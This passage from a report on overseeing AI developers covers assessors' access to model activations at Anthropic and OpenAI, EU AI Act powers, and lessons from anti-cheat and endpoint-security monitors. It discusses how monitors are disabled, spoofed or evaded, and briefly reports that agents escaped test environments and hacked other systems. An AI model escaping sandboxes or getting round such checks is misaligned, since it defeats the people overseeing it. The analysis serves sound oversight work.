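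*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article, gives more of the terms. METR's access to internal tools is roughly the same as that of Anthropic's risk-assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues. Anthropic can't block publication and can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

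These descriptions don't mention activations. Anthropic's researchers use probes and similar tools on their own models, so METR may be able to use them too. If it does, the exception for architectures could matter. Readers need to know something about a model's layers to judge a result from a probe, and METR might have to leave those details out of its report even if it could see them.

METR's earlier work for Anthropic shows how much the terms of access vary. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, although the review was critical. The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples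 that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In a second project, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR saw more but could publish less. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that from August to October 2026, METR saw internal training measurements and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed researchers. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

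For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information. The evaluators report that it redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove details that could help competitors move faster. The evaluators could publish their main conclusions and list the important evidence they had to leave out, but METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

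METR's access still revealed information that the public could not otherwise have learned. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, however, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

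The public statement fairly summarized the central estimate, and nobody has accused Anthropic of falsifying anything here, but the statement left out the uncertainty that mattered most for the threshold. An exported probe score could mislead an overseer in the same way, which is a reason to ask for the underlying activations as well.

### OpenAI's four agreements

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors can use model checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But each assessor receives only what OpenAI considers necessary for its project.

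Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. According to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the team will study subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own alignment or the controls on it, or those of its successors. It will examine whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. For the first stage, OpenAI provides selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems, and computing power for the team's own tests.

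METR is studying OpenAI's largest training run to date that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. It is looking for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run, and can query checkpoints and read records of the model's behaviour and of the monitoring.

The best-documented access terms are those for Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory that is reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI runs only internally, and read their raw chains of thought. They can also see selected tests, many transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. The access listed in the announcement does not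 include activations.

Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and also approves the staff. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish anything about the internal-only models. Transluce accepts no payment, and it will report which requests OpenAI approved or declined and how that affected its conclusions. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will receive the unredacted findings.

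A public list of declined requests is useful because refusals are otherwise easy to overlook. If OpenAI declined a request from Transluce for activations, the public would know about the refusal, even if the reason stayed unclear.

Goodfire, a company that develops tools for studying models' internals, is the clearest example of an outside group analysing activations. OpenAI says Goodfire's researchers will use the company's own platform to analyse model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs and to improve alignment. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

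Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, and that description seems fair. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An outside team that helps a developer find faults is valuable, but a regulator or the public can't rely on it as they would on an independent inspector. The project does show that OpenAI can let outsiders work with a model's internals when it wants to.

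The table compares the terms, with Anthropic's arrangement in the first row.

| Assessor | Who chooses the material | Are internals included? | Who runs the tools | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR, using tools like those of Anthropic's risk teams | Not specified | METR, on Anthropic's systems | METR, with redactions in set categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI, for four agreed questions | Not specified | Apollo Research, with computing power from OpenAI | Apollo Research, but OpenAI can request redactions |
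| METR at OpenAI | METR, within one training run | Not specified | METR | METR, but OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, though Transluce can ask for more | Not on the list | Transluce, partly with its own tools | Transluce, but not for internal-only models, and OpenAI can request redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not specified | Yes | Goodfire, with its own platform | Goodfire publishes some findings, mainly serves OpenAI |

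All five are forms of cooperative access, because the developer's systems supply the data. An assessor who works on site can talk to engineers, read the code and notice inconsistencies, which makes a falsified record harder to maintain than if the assessor only received a file. Nobody has measured how large this advantage is.

### Whether OpenAI's access matches its promise

Several researchers say that the access OpenAI has given outside assessors is too limited. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors' projects are very narrow in scope and that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo Research's team, the team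 must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access.

Apollo Research can publish information from its conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so. OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove evidence that is confidential, but it can't ask for evidence to be removed merely because a finding is unfavourable.

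OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards for embedded assessments yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Its head of external assessments, Lama Ahmad, described the access as deep and said it covers the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims under review.

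Those reasons justify starting with a pilot, but OpenAI's pilots still fall short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Anthropic gave METR broader access a month earlier, also without a standard to follow. Mowshowitz reaches a similar conclusion, though he welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to run them. GovAI recommends continuous assessment, but Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo Research's four months.

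The critics focus on staff and messages, which matter for learning how a company makes decisions. For checking activations, the more important omission is that no agreement gives an independent assessor an explicit right to them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants assessors to test its safeguards with "grey box access", which may or may not include activations. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is reasonable for a security flaw, but a probe run before the fix may no longer match the model the public uses.

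### What developers could export today

The software for exporting activations largely exists, because Google and OpenAI already run probes or similar classifiers on their own models. Either company could start by sending an overseer the scores from these classifiers. At 2 bytes per score, one probe produces 2 MB per million tokens, compared with 16 GB for the activations of one layer in the Llama example.

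The overseer could send its own probe to avoid depending on the developer's choice. A linear probe for the Llama model is 8,193 numbers, or about 16 KB. The developer could run it on ordinary traffic and return the scores, keeping the users' conversations in its own hands. However, the developer would learn what the probe measures, and someone would still have to check a sample of the scores by replay.

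METR's access to monitoring records at OpenAI might already include scores like these, but the published description is not that specific.

Researchers already use a more flexible kind of export for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Large open-weight models need more computing power than most universities have, so the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US research service, keeps them running on shared machines.

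1. The researcher writes a short program with a software library called NNsight, marking which activations to save or change.
2. The library sends the program to NDIF's servers.
3. NDIF runs the model on the researcher's input and carries out the marked steps as the model reaches them.
4. The server returns the saved values, so the researcher never has to download or run the model.

A developer could offer an overseer the same service for a closed model. The weights would stay on the developer's machines, and the overseer could choose the layers, inputs and probe. The overseer could also steer the model, which is impossible with only a stored record.

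The service is harder to offer for closed models for two reasons. First, activations can help someone reconstruct parts of a model, so the developer would want to limit how many an overseer can collect. Second, an NDIF user who doubts a result can download the weights and repeat the computation elsewhere, but for a closed model this independent check is possible only if the developer gives the weights to a trusted laboratory.

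### Reading open-weight models without cooperation

An outsider needs neither the developer's permission nor special hardware to access the internals of an open-weight model. Anyone with enough computing power can run the model, record every activation and train probes on them. The activations come from the outsider's own software, so the developer cannot falsify them.

But these activations come from the outsider's copy of the model. A company that offers the same model to customers may have compressed it, retrained it or added hidden instructions, each of which changes the activations. The comparison of companies offering Kimi K2 found large differences, which could have arisen without any cheating. To learn about a particular service, an overseer has to check its replies against the public weights, using the replay methods described earlier, or obtain records from the company that runs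 it.

Open weights thus give an overseer access to a model, but they are not enough to oversee a company. They are most useful for preparation. Before it negotiates with the developer of a closed model, an overseer can develop its probes on open models, learn how often the probes raise false alarms and find out which layers it needs. The transfer experiments suggest that it would still have to test each probe on labelled data from the closed model.

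### What EU law lets the Commission demand

All access so far has been voluntary, and developers can end it. The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission powers over companies that provide general-purpose AI models, including large language models. The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026.

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation that the Act requires a provider to keep, and any additional information it needs to assess whether the provider complies. If that is not enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale risks from the most capable models. The Commission can appoint independent experts for the evaluation, and can request access to the model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". (An API is an interface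 through which one program sends requests to another.)

Neither article mentions activations or weights. The phrase "further appropriate technical means" seems broad enough to include an interface that returns activations, at least when the Commission can explain why outputs are not enough. The experiments on evaluation awareness would help the Commission explain this. A provider could object that the request is disproportionate or endangers its trade secrets, and a court might have to decide.

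The EU's code of practice for these models calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, doesn't specify what this means in practice. Article 92 leaves the detailed arrangements for evaluations to rules the Commission must adopt. Those rules would be a natural place to list the layers, formats and checks that an evaluator can ask for.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently refuses access to the model, ignores a request for information, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The fine can be up to 3% of the provider's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million.

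For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum penalty is $1.5 billion, the same as in the earlier example of when falsification is profitable. The law lets the Commission impose a substantial penalty, but the chance of detecting falsification still depends on technical checks.

The maximum penalty is the same for refusing access as for lying. This deliberately makes refusal expensive, which gives an honest company with trade secrets to protect a good reason to cooperate. A dishonest company may decide to falsify its records instead, because the Commission notices every refusal but may never notice a falsified record. A power to compel access therefore increases the need for replay or some other check on those records.

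The procedure also gives a provider time to prepare. The Commission can hold a dialogue with the provider before requesting access, and the formal request must state its purpose and set a deadline. A provider that knows which records the Commission wants could select or alter them. The Commission could reduce this risk by requiring the provider to commit to all the records first, as in Godinot and colleagues' protocol.

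These powers may soon get their first test. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) adds that some lawyers consider such testing exempt, because the Act excludes certain research. If they are right, the Commission's powers could be strong once a model is on the market but much weaker during its development, when the Hugging Face incident arose.

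### The US proposal for evaluators inside companies

The United States has no comparable law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals before Congress at the start of December 2026. One of them, a discussion draft of a SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Such evaluators would resemble METR's team at Anthropic, except that the company could not choose them or send them away. Their permanent presence would have an advantage over the EU's formal requests, because they could ask for a record without weeks of notice. They might also learn which records exist, whereas an outside authority that has never seen a company's systems may not know what to request.

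### Why an order usually produces an export

Even when an authority orders a company to hand over activations, the company's software records them, so the authority receives an export. Government evaluators who use the company's tools in its offices also depend on that software to record activations.

Compulsory access becomes extraction only if inspectors use their own equipment to collect data from the hardware, for example by copying its memory or recording the traffic between its chips. Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act don't explicitly let the Commission enter a data centre and attach a device. EU competition law comes closer, since it lets Commission inspectors enter a company's premises, copy its records and seal rooms. Legislators could create a similar power for AI.

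Inspectors with that power would still face the technical obstacles to reading memory, including confidential computing. A law could require the developer to switch off that protection or supply the keys, and to describe the memory layout, but the inspectors would then partly depend on the developer again.

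## Case histories from anti-cheat and endpoint security software

Attaching an inspector's own equipment to a developer's machines would be new in AI, but two older industries already run monitors on computers that someone else may control. Online game publishers put anti-cheat software on players' PCs, and security companies put endpoint detection software on their customers' laptops and servers to watch for intruders.

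Anti-cheat software is a closer comparison than endpoint security software for an overseer that distrusts a developer, because a cheating player owns the machine and wants the monitor to fail, whereas a business that buys endpoint software wants it to work. The University of Birmingham's *Windows kernel defenses aren't enough to stop a lucrative game cheating market* states that the end user "is the attacker and will help the attack succeed". Endpoint software is useful here mainly for its independent tests and one very expensive failure.

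### Cheats as a form of extraction

The two main kinds of cheat in shooter games are wallhacks, which show the player where opponents are hiding, and aimbots, which aim the player's weapon. Both depend on reading players' positions from the game's memory. This is a kind of non-cooperative access because the cheat does it without the game company's help.

Cheat makers also face the semantic gap. They must find where the game stores each value, and an update can move everything. *Watching the Watchers* (Collins, Muench and Chothia, 2025), a talk at the security conference Black Hat, describes a defence that gives players' copies of a game different layouts and changes them at intervals. But *Anti-Cheat* (Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues, 2024), a study of 11 popular shooters, found cheats on sale for all of them.

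Game cheats show that persistent outsiders can read the memory of a program whose maker is trying to stop them. This is mildly encouraging for extracting model internals without the developer's cooperation. However, a cheat maker can install the game at home and study it for months, which an overseer can't do with an AI developer's servers.

### From checks inside the game to checks on the whole machine

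Windows runs software at two levels of privilege. Ordinary programs run in user mode, where Windows isolates them from one another. The core of the operating system, called the kernel, and the drivers that control hardware run in kernel mode, with far fewer restrictions.

The first anti-cheat systems ran in user mode alongside the game. They checked the game's files against a list of approved hashes, looked for suspicious programs and tried to stop anyone from analysing the game while it ran. A cheat on the same machine could have the same privileges as the monitor, so neither had a lasting advantage.

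From the mid-2000s, publishers moved their monitors into the kernel. Windows normally loads kernel code only if it carries an approved signature, which anti-cheat companies can get but cheat sellers can't. Most of these monitors start with the game, so they can't observe what happened on the machine earlier. Vanguard, Riot Games' monitor for its shooter Valorant, starts with the operating system instead. Valorant won't run unless Vanguard's driver was loaded when the computer started.

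The latest anti-cheat measure is to require evidence from the hardware. Activision's *Ready for Launch* (2025) announced that Call of Duty: Black Ops 7 would run on a PC only with Secure Boot, which blocks unapproved software during start-up, and a TPM, a security chip that can attest to how the machine started. Microsoft's servers check the attestation. Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2026) explains that cheaters can make checks on their own PCs report "all clear". Since June 2026, players who fail the remote check have had access to only one type of match in each of two games, where they meet only other players who failed.

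Some honest players also fail these security checks. Activision acknowledges that certain versions of AMD's TPM software return an error, and that only the manufacturers can fix such faults. EA_Leeuw, a community manager at Electronic Arts, reported in a post about *Battlefield 6* that 1.5% of PC players could not turn on Secure Boot. An AI overseer would have an easier time, because a data centre has thousands of similar machines and professional staff to repair them.

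Hardware can also give a false report because of a bug. In December 2025, Riot Games disclosed that some motherboards reported to the operating system that a memory protection was active when it had not started correctly. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability in UEFI firmware modules prevents IOMMU initialization on some UEFI-based motherboards* (2025) confirmed the fault, which left machines open to devices that read or change memory before the operating system's defences load. An attestation can therefore be false if the lowest-level component that contributes to it is faulty.

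A monitor can be less intrusive when the hardware provides better evidence. According to Windows Forum's *Windows 11 Anti-Cheat Compared* (2026), Riot now lets players load Vanguard only on demand if their PC runs a recent version of Windows and passes six security checks. An AI developer might be more willing to accept attestation if it got a similar concession.

### How well the defences work

Collins and colleagues' 2024 study is the best independent evidence on the strength of these systems. The researchers wrote 14 harmless tests, each imitating something a cheat does, and ran them against the 11 games. They ranked the games by how many tests the anti-cheat system stopped and how severely it responded. They also recorded, for 37 days, which cheats nine sellers listed as working. The table shows the results for seven of the games.

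| Game | Where the monitor runs | Strength rank | Average share of time that cheats worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valorant | Kernel, from start-up | 1 | 50.0% |
| Fortnite | Kernel | 2 | 69.8% |
| Battlefield 2042 | Kernel | 3 | 87.7% |
| Overwatch 2 | User mode | 6 | 73.8% |
| Call of Duty: Warzone | Kernel | 8 | 72.4% |
| Counter-Strike 2 | User mode | 9 (tied) | 86.2% |
| Battlefield 1 | Mostly on the server | 11 | 98.0% |

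Cheats for games with stronger defences had higher prices (correlation 0.948) and worked for less time (−0.765). A game's popularity had almost no relation to the price of its cheats. Collins and colleagues conclude that stronger defences raise the attacker's costs, probably because they take more work to defeat.

The result for prices is convincing, but the result for working time depends heavily on the games at the two ends of the ranking. Among the games ranked third to eighth, cheats worked more of the time against the stronger defences, the reverse of the overall trend. The data also come from sellers' own status pages, and sellers may exaggerate.

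For every game except Rainbow Six Siege, at least one cheat worked throughout the 37 days. Even in Valorant, where the average was 50%, a player who could pay for the best product, or switch between several, may have had no interruption. This matters for oversight because a dishonest developer needs only one method that works.

Kernel access didn't guarantee a higher ranking either. Overwatch 2, whose monitor runs in user mode, ranked above two games with kernel monitors. One of these, Warzone, detected none of the tests that ran in the kernel. A monitor's privileges limit what it can detect, but developers still have to write checks that use those privileges. An overseer that negotiated deep access to a model but lacked the staff to analyse the data would have the same problem.

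*A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (2025) similarly concludes that robust defences make cheating more expensive and troublesome but do not eradicate it.

### What publishers' own figures leave out

Publishers report much better results than these. Activision said that nearly 99% of matches in the test release of Black Ops 7 had no cheaters, and that its systems detected cheaters within a median of under three matches. In the week after Battlefield 6 came out in October 2025, EA said that cheaters affected about 2% of matches. heise online's *"Battlefield 6": EA Satisfied with Fight Against Cheaters* reports that the figure fluctuated over the following weeks.

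Publishers can count only the cheaters they detect or suspect. If EA missed half of the affected matches, the real share would be 4% instead of the official 2%. EA also uses player reports, which help it measure obvious cheating but not cheats that imitate a good human player. Even at the official rate, someone who plays 50 matches has about a 64% chance of meeting at least one cheater, if cheaters are spread evenly.

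EA tracks 190 cheat programs, devices and sellers, and EA_Leeuw reports that 183 of them had announced failures, detections or downtime since the launch. The 183 include cheats that failed briefly and came back. The other seven had announced no trouble, and they could be enough to supply everyone willing to switch.

Ban counts are even harder to interpret. GamesRadar+ reported that Activision had banned more than 263,000 *Call of Duty* cheaters during part of 2026. That number would rise if detection improved or if more people cheated. An overseer could misread its own record in the same way, since a year without detected falsification might mean that developers were honest or that the test was weak.

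Early results may not last. According to Windows Central's *Activision's Team RICOCHET shares more anti-cheat data from Black Ops 7's beta*, the previous Call of Duty also started well. Then a data outage disabled its anti-cheat system, and players complained of frequent cheating long afterwards.

### Checks that run on the publisher's own servers

A publisher can avoid trusting the player's PC by doing more of the work on its own servers. In the strictest designs, the server or a referee checks every change in the game before it takes effect. This resembles replay because a trusted machine checks independently whether a reported result is possible. *A Systematic Review* lists heavier server load and more delay as drawbacks, so many publishers partly trust the PC.

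Publishers can also analyse behaviour, as Activision does by training models on players' aim, movement and reaction times to recognise play that no human could manage. Such methods don't need access to the player's machine, but they detect only statistical anomalies, and Collins and colleagues note that some aimbots already imitate natural aiming. Testing an AI model by its outputs has the same weakness.

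A third approach is to send the PC less information. Silva reports in *Call of Duty* that Activision is adding "server culling" to its next game to combat wallhacks. Culling generally means that the server withholds the positions of opponents the player can't see, so a cheat on the PC can't reveal them. This approach has no counterpart in AI oversight, because the developer's own machines produce the activations.

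### The cost to privacy and security

A monitor with enough privileges to catch a cheat could also do a lot of damage. In *If It Looks Like a Rootkit and Deceives Like a Rootkit*, Dorner and Klausner (2024) compared four kernel anti-cheat systems with rootkits, which are malicious programs that hide deep in a computer. They gave each system one point for each of seven properties it had, such as evading inspection, starting with the operating system, sending data out and being hard to remove.

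Dorner and Klausner scored four anti-cheat systems on how closely they resemble rootkits, setting the threshold for "rootkit-like" at 4. FACEIT Anti-Cheat scored 5, Vanguard 4, BattlEye 3 and Easy Anti-Cheat 2. Flame, a real rootkit, also scored 5. FACEIT received its fifth point largely because it gave no clear instructions for removal. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and the scale doesn't distinguish between a monitor that hides from cheaters and malware that hides from its victim.

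All four systems sent information about the player's machine to a company's servers. Easy Anti-Cheat did so continuously, whether or not the player was under suspicion. FACEIT told players to turn off a Windows feature that protects memory, which made their PCs less secure. Vanguard's makers could disable or uninstall it remotely, and Dorner and Klausner warn that an attacker who took over this function could reach the kernel.

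An AI developer would raise the same objections to an overseer's monitor, and the developer's model weights and user conversations are worth far more than the private files on a gamer's PC.

Anti-cheat companies also depend on secrecy in a way that an overseer could not. All four systems disguise their own code, and Activision won't say which cheats lead to an immediate ban because "Cheaters read these blogs, too". Players have to accept this to play. A developer, or a rival state under a treaty, would probably refuse a device it couldn't inspect. Baker and colleagues therefore propose simple public designs, but these show the developer exactly what the device checks.

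### What endpoint sensors record and what they miss

Endpoint detection software records events on a machine, such as program starts, file changes and connections to other computers. It tries to recognise attacks from these events in time to stop them. Customers can't easily compare products, so since 2018 the nonprofit MITRE has staged attacks that imitate those of known hacking groups and published what each product detected.

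MITRE separates recording an event from recognising it. A product earns the lowest grade, telemetry, if it records an event but raises no alarm. Higher grades require the product to flag the event as malicious and to explain the attacker's purpose and method.

Vendors have blurred this distinction in their advertising. In *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2024) examined a claim by the security company CrowdStrike that it had detected all 20 steps in a 2020 test. Those steps contained 174 smaller ones. CrowdStrike's product missed 22 of these and detected another 88 without raising an alarm, so it raised alarms for 64, or 37%. Other vendors had similar results.

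The products were good at recording programs as they started, but in the same test only about 40% of the products recorded encrypted connections or the contents of common network protocols. Coverage improved in the next round, in 2022, when half the products recorded more than about 85% of the steps. These figures are several years old and are weak evidence about current products.

Products also did better when they could connect events. In 2022, 21 of 22 stopped an attack that began with a malicious document and continued through several suspicious actions. Only 12 stopped a two-step test in which both steps copied system data, which an administrator might do for legitimate reasons. Shen and colleagues conclude that single steps often provide too little evidence for a product to act on.

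An overseer should expect a similar gap between having activations and noticing what is in them. A developer that claims its monitoring "covers" every layer may mean only that it stores the activations. The useful figure is the share of known test cases that triggered an alarm, with a clear definition of a case. Single records may also look harmless, so an overseer that receives scattered samples could miss a pattern that would be obvious across a whole conversation.

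### Attackers who go after the sensor

Intruders often try to disable endpoint sensors first. In their 2025 talk, Collins and colleagues list the ransomware group BlackByte and APT41, which security researchers link to China, among the groups that have used tools against these sensors. Several anti-cheat products already blocked the software these groups relied on. The speakers conclude that cheats and anti-cheats develop faster than malware and endpoint products, perhaps because cheaters test the defences every day and pay for quick results.

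A disabled sensor is especially dangerous if missing reports look normal. Riot won't let the game start without the monitor, so a player gains nothing by removing it. An endpoint security company can't shut down a hospital's computers just because one sensor has stopped reporting. An AI overseer would need a response to missing data agreed in advance, since a developer could explain almost any gap as a technical fault.

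### The CrowdStrike failure

The kernel access that makes a monitor effective also means that a serious fault in it stops the whole machine, because kernel software shares one memory space. A fault in a user-mode program usually crashes only that program.

In July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers an improperly tested update, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft to Preview New Windows Endpoint Security Platform After CrowdStrike Outage* (2025). Windows computers around the world crashed, then crashed again as soon as they restarted. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices were affected. No attacker was involved, and the customers had chosen and paid for the product.

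The failure shows a conflict in the design of any monitor. Attackers change their methods constantly, so the monitor needs frequent updates, but each update to privileged software could break every machine that runs it. Vendors can reduce the risk by testing more and by updating a few machines first, but the delay gives attackers more time.

AI developers would have good reason to worry about an outage. If a faulty monitor stopped 100,000 GPUs that rent for $2 an hour each, the idle hardware alone would cost about $4.8 million a day. The risk depends on where the monitor is installed. Monitoring software inside the serving system could stop a model from running. An optical splitter on a network cable has no software to update, which gives passive taps an advantage unrelated to trust.

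### The dispute over access to the kernel

Security companies and Microsoft had argued about access to the kernel long before 2024. In 2005, Microsoft began preventing other companies' software from modifying the kernel in 64-bit Windows. Symantec and McAfee, whose products had relied on such modifications, objected loudly before the release of Windows Vista. They suspected Microsoft, which was starting to sell its own security software, of using the change against competitors. Microsoft agreed to supply official interfaces instead, and in 2009 it promised the European Commission that other security vendors would get the same access as its own products.

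The CrowdStrike failure revived debate over security vendors' access to the Windows kernel. SecurityWeek's *Post-CrowdStrike Fallout* reports that after a one-day summit with vendors in 2024, Microsoft planned new features that would let security products operate "outside of kernel mode". According to Techyes' *Microsoft windows security kernel access features crowdstrike*, partners and regulators pressed the company not to make the change unilaterally. ThreatDown objects in *Microsoft might kick security vendors out of the Windows kernel* that less access could weaken protection. ThreatDown has a commercial interest because it sells security software, but the objection is reasonable.

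Microsoft consulted its rivals, and feedback from vendors including CrowdStrike influenced its plans, according to CRN's *Upcoming Microsoft Security, Resilience Updates Includes Ability To Run Services*. CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates* says that selected companies were due to get a private preview of the new platform in July 2025, and that their products run on it in user mode, like ordinary applications. It is unclear how many outside products have moved out of the kernel since then.

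Help Net Security's *Microsoft changes how Defender for Endpoint EDR updates are delivered on Windows* (2026) reports that updates to Microsoft's endpoint sensor will come through Microsoft Update and will rarely require a restart.

In the terms used for AI oversight, Microsoft is moving security vendors from extraction towards export. Instead of inspecting the system directly through a kernel driver, vendors that use Microsoft's interface see what Windows reports and have to trust that it is complete. They lose some independence, but their customers' computers are less likely to crash.

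This trade makes sense for endpoint security because Microsoft and the customer both want to find the intruder, although Microsoft also competes with the security vendors. An AI developer that supplied the interface for its own inspection would be the party under suspicion, so it would have a much stronger reason to leave something out. A closer equivalent would be an interface from a chip maker or cloud company with no stake in the result.

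The 2009 promise is a more useful precedent. Outsiders were to receive the same access as the platform owner's own products, so regulators could check compliance without deciding which technical features security software needs. Apollo Research's request that outside evaluators get the same access as a developer's own evaluators follows this principle.

### What the comparison supports for AI

The lesson with the best evidence is to raise the cost of cheating, but the sums involved in game cheating and AI oversight are very different. Collins and colleagues estimate that the top cheat sites each earn about $5 million a year. In the earlier inspection-game example, falsifying was worth $100 million on average at a 20% chance of detection, so a technical barrier would remove the profit only if overcoming it cost more than $100 million.

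Estimates of the cheat market differ widely. Collins and colleagues put the revenue of 80 mostly European and American sites at $12.8 million to $73.2 million a year. TechSpot's *Activision says the global video game cheat market* reports that a study by the security firm Intorqa, which Activision cites, puts the cheat economy at $5.1 billion to $13.8 billion. The first estimate excludes Asian sites and forum sales, but this probably doesn't explain a difference of roughly 70 times or more. Even the larger sum is divided among many sellers, whereas a single AI developer could spend its whole budget on one deception.

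The developer is also in a stronger technical position than a cheat seller. The seller needs a product that thousands of customers can install on ordinary copies of Windows, so it can't ask them to replace the operating system. Collins and colleagues therefore assume an attacker without full control of the machine. A developer can rewrite any layer of its own software, so the measured success of anti-cheat systems was against an opponent weaker than a developer would be.

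Attestation works for AI oversight only if the parts are made by companies independent of the developer being inspected. Activision can rely on it because the player doesn't make the security chip or run Microsoft's servers. An overseer could similarly rely on Nvidia when a developer uses Nvidia's chips. But Google designs its own AI chips, so a signature from one would come from the company under inspection. The overseer would then need another party to examine the chips or hold the signing keys.

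Continual updating works well against cheats in games. When the makers of The Finals released a small fix, half of the cheats that Collins and colleagues were watching stopped working within a day. A later patch took five cheats offline for two to seven days. An overseer would struggle to update hardware this quickly if both sides had to review it, since every change would need a new review. It could more easily update the parts that the developer doesn't have to approve, such as its probes, its secret test cases and its choice of records to replay.

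Legal penalties should work much better against AI developers than against people who cheat at games or sell cheats. Cheating at games is not a crime in most countries, and a banned player can often open a new account for free. The game company Bungie won $6.7 million in damages from one cheat seller, but the seller's site stayed in business. When Activision sent legal demands to cheat makers, some continued under new names. There are only a few frontier AI developers, and all of them have known addresses, large assets and customers who would notice a change of name. This is probably the largest advantage an AI overseer has, although a penalty deters only a developer that expects to be caught.

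The small number of developers is also a disadvantage for oversight. Game publishers learn from hundreds of thousands of confirmed cheaters and can measure whether a new check catches more of them. An AI overseer may never have a confirmed case of activation spoofing to learn from, and would have to test its methods on examples it made itself. Publishers can also tolerate some failures, since a game in which 98% of matches are fair is a success. But if one of five leading developers deceived its overseer about a dangerous model, that would be a serious failure even if the other four were honest.

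Physical access is easier for an AI overseer than for a game publisher. A publisher can't send someone to watch a player's PC, so it has to rely on software. An AI overseer could use inspectors and sealed enclosures. These are expensive per site, but a large AI developer runs far fewer data centres than a popular game has players.

A game publisher's greatest leverage is its ability to refuse service. Players tolerate intrusive monitors and change their PC settings because they can't join a match otherwise. During Battlefield 6's test release, the share of players with Secure Boot rose from 62.5% to 92.5%. An overseer of AI models has no such leverage unless a government provides it, for example by allowing a model on the market only while an approved monitor is running.
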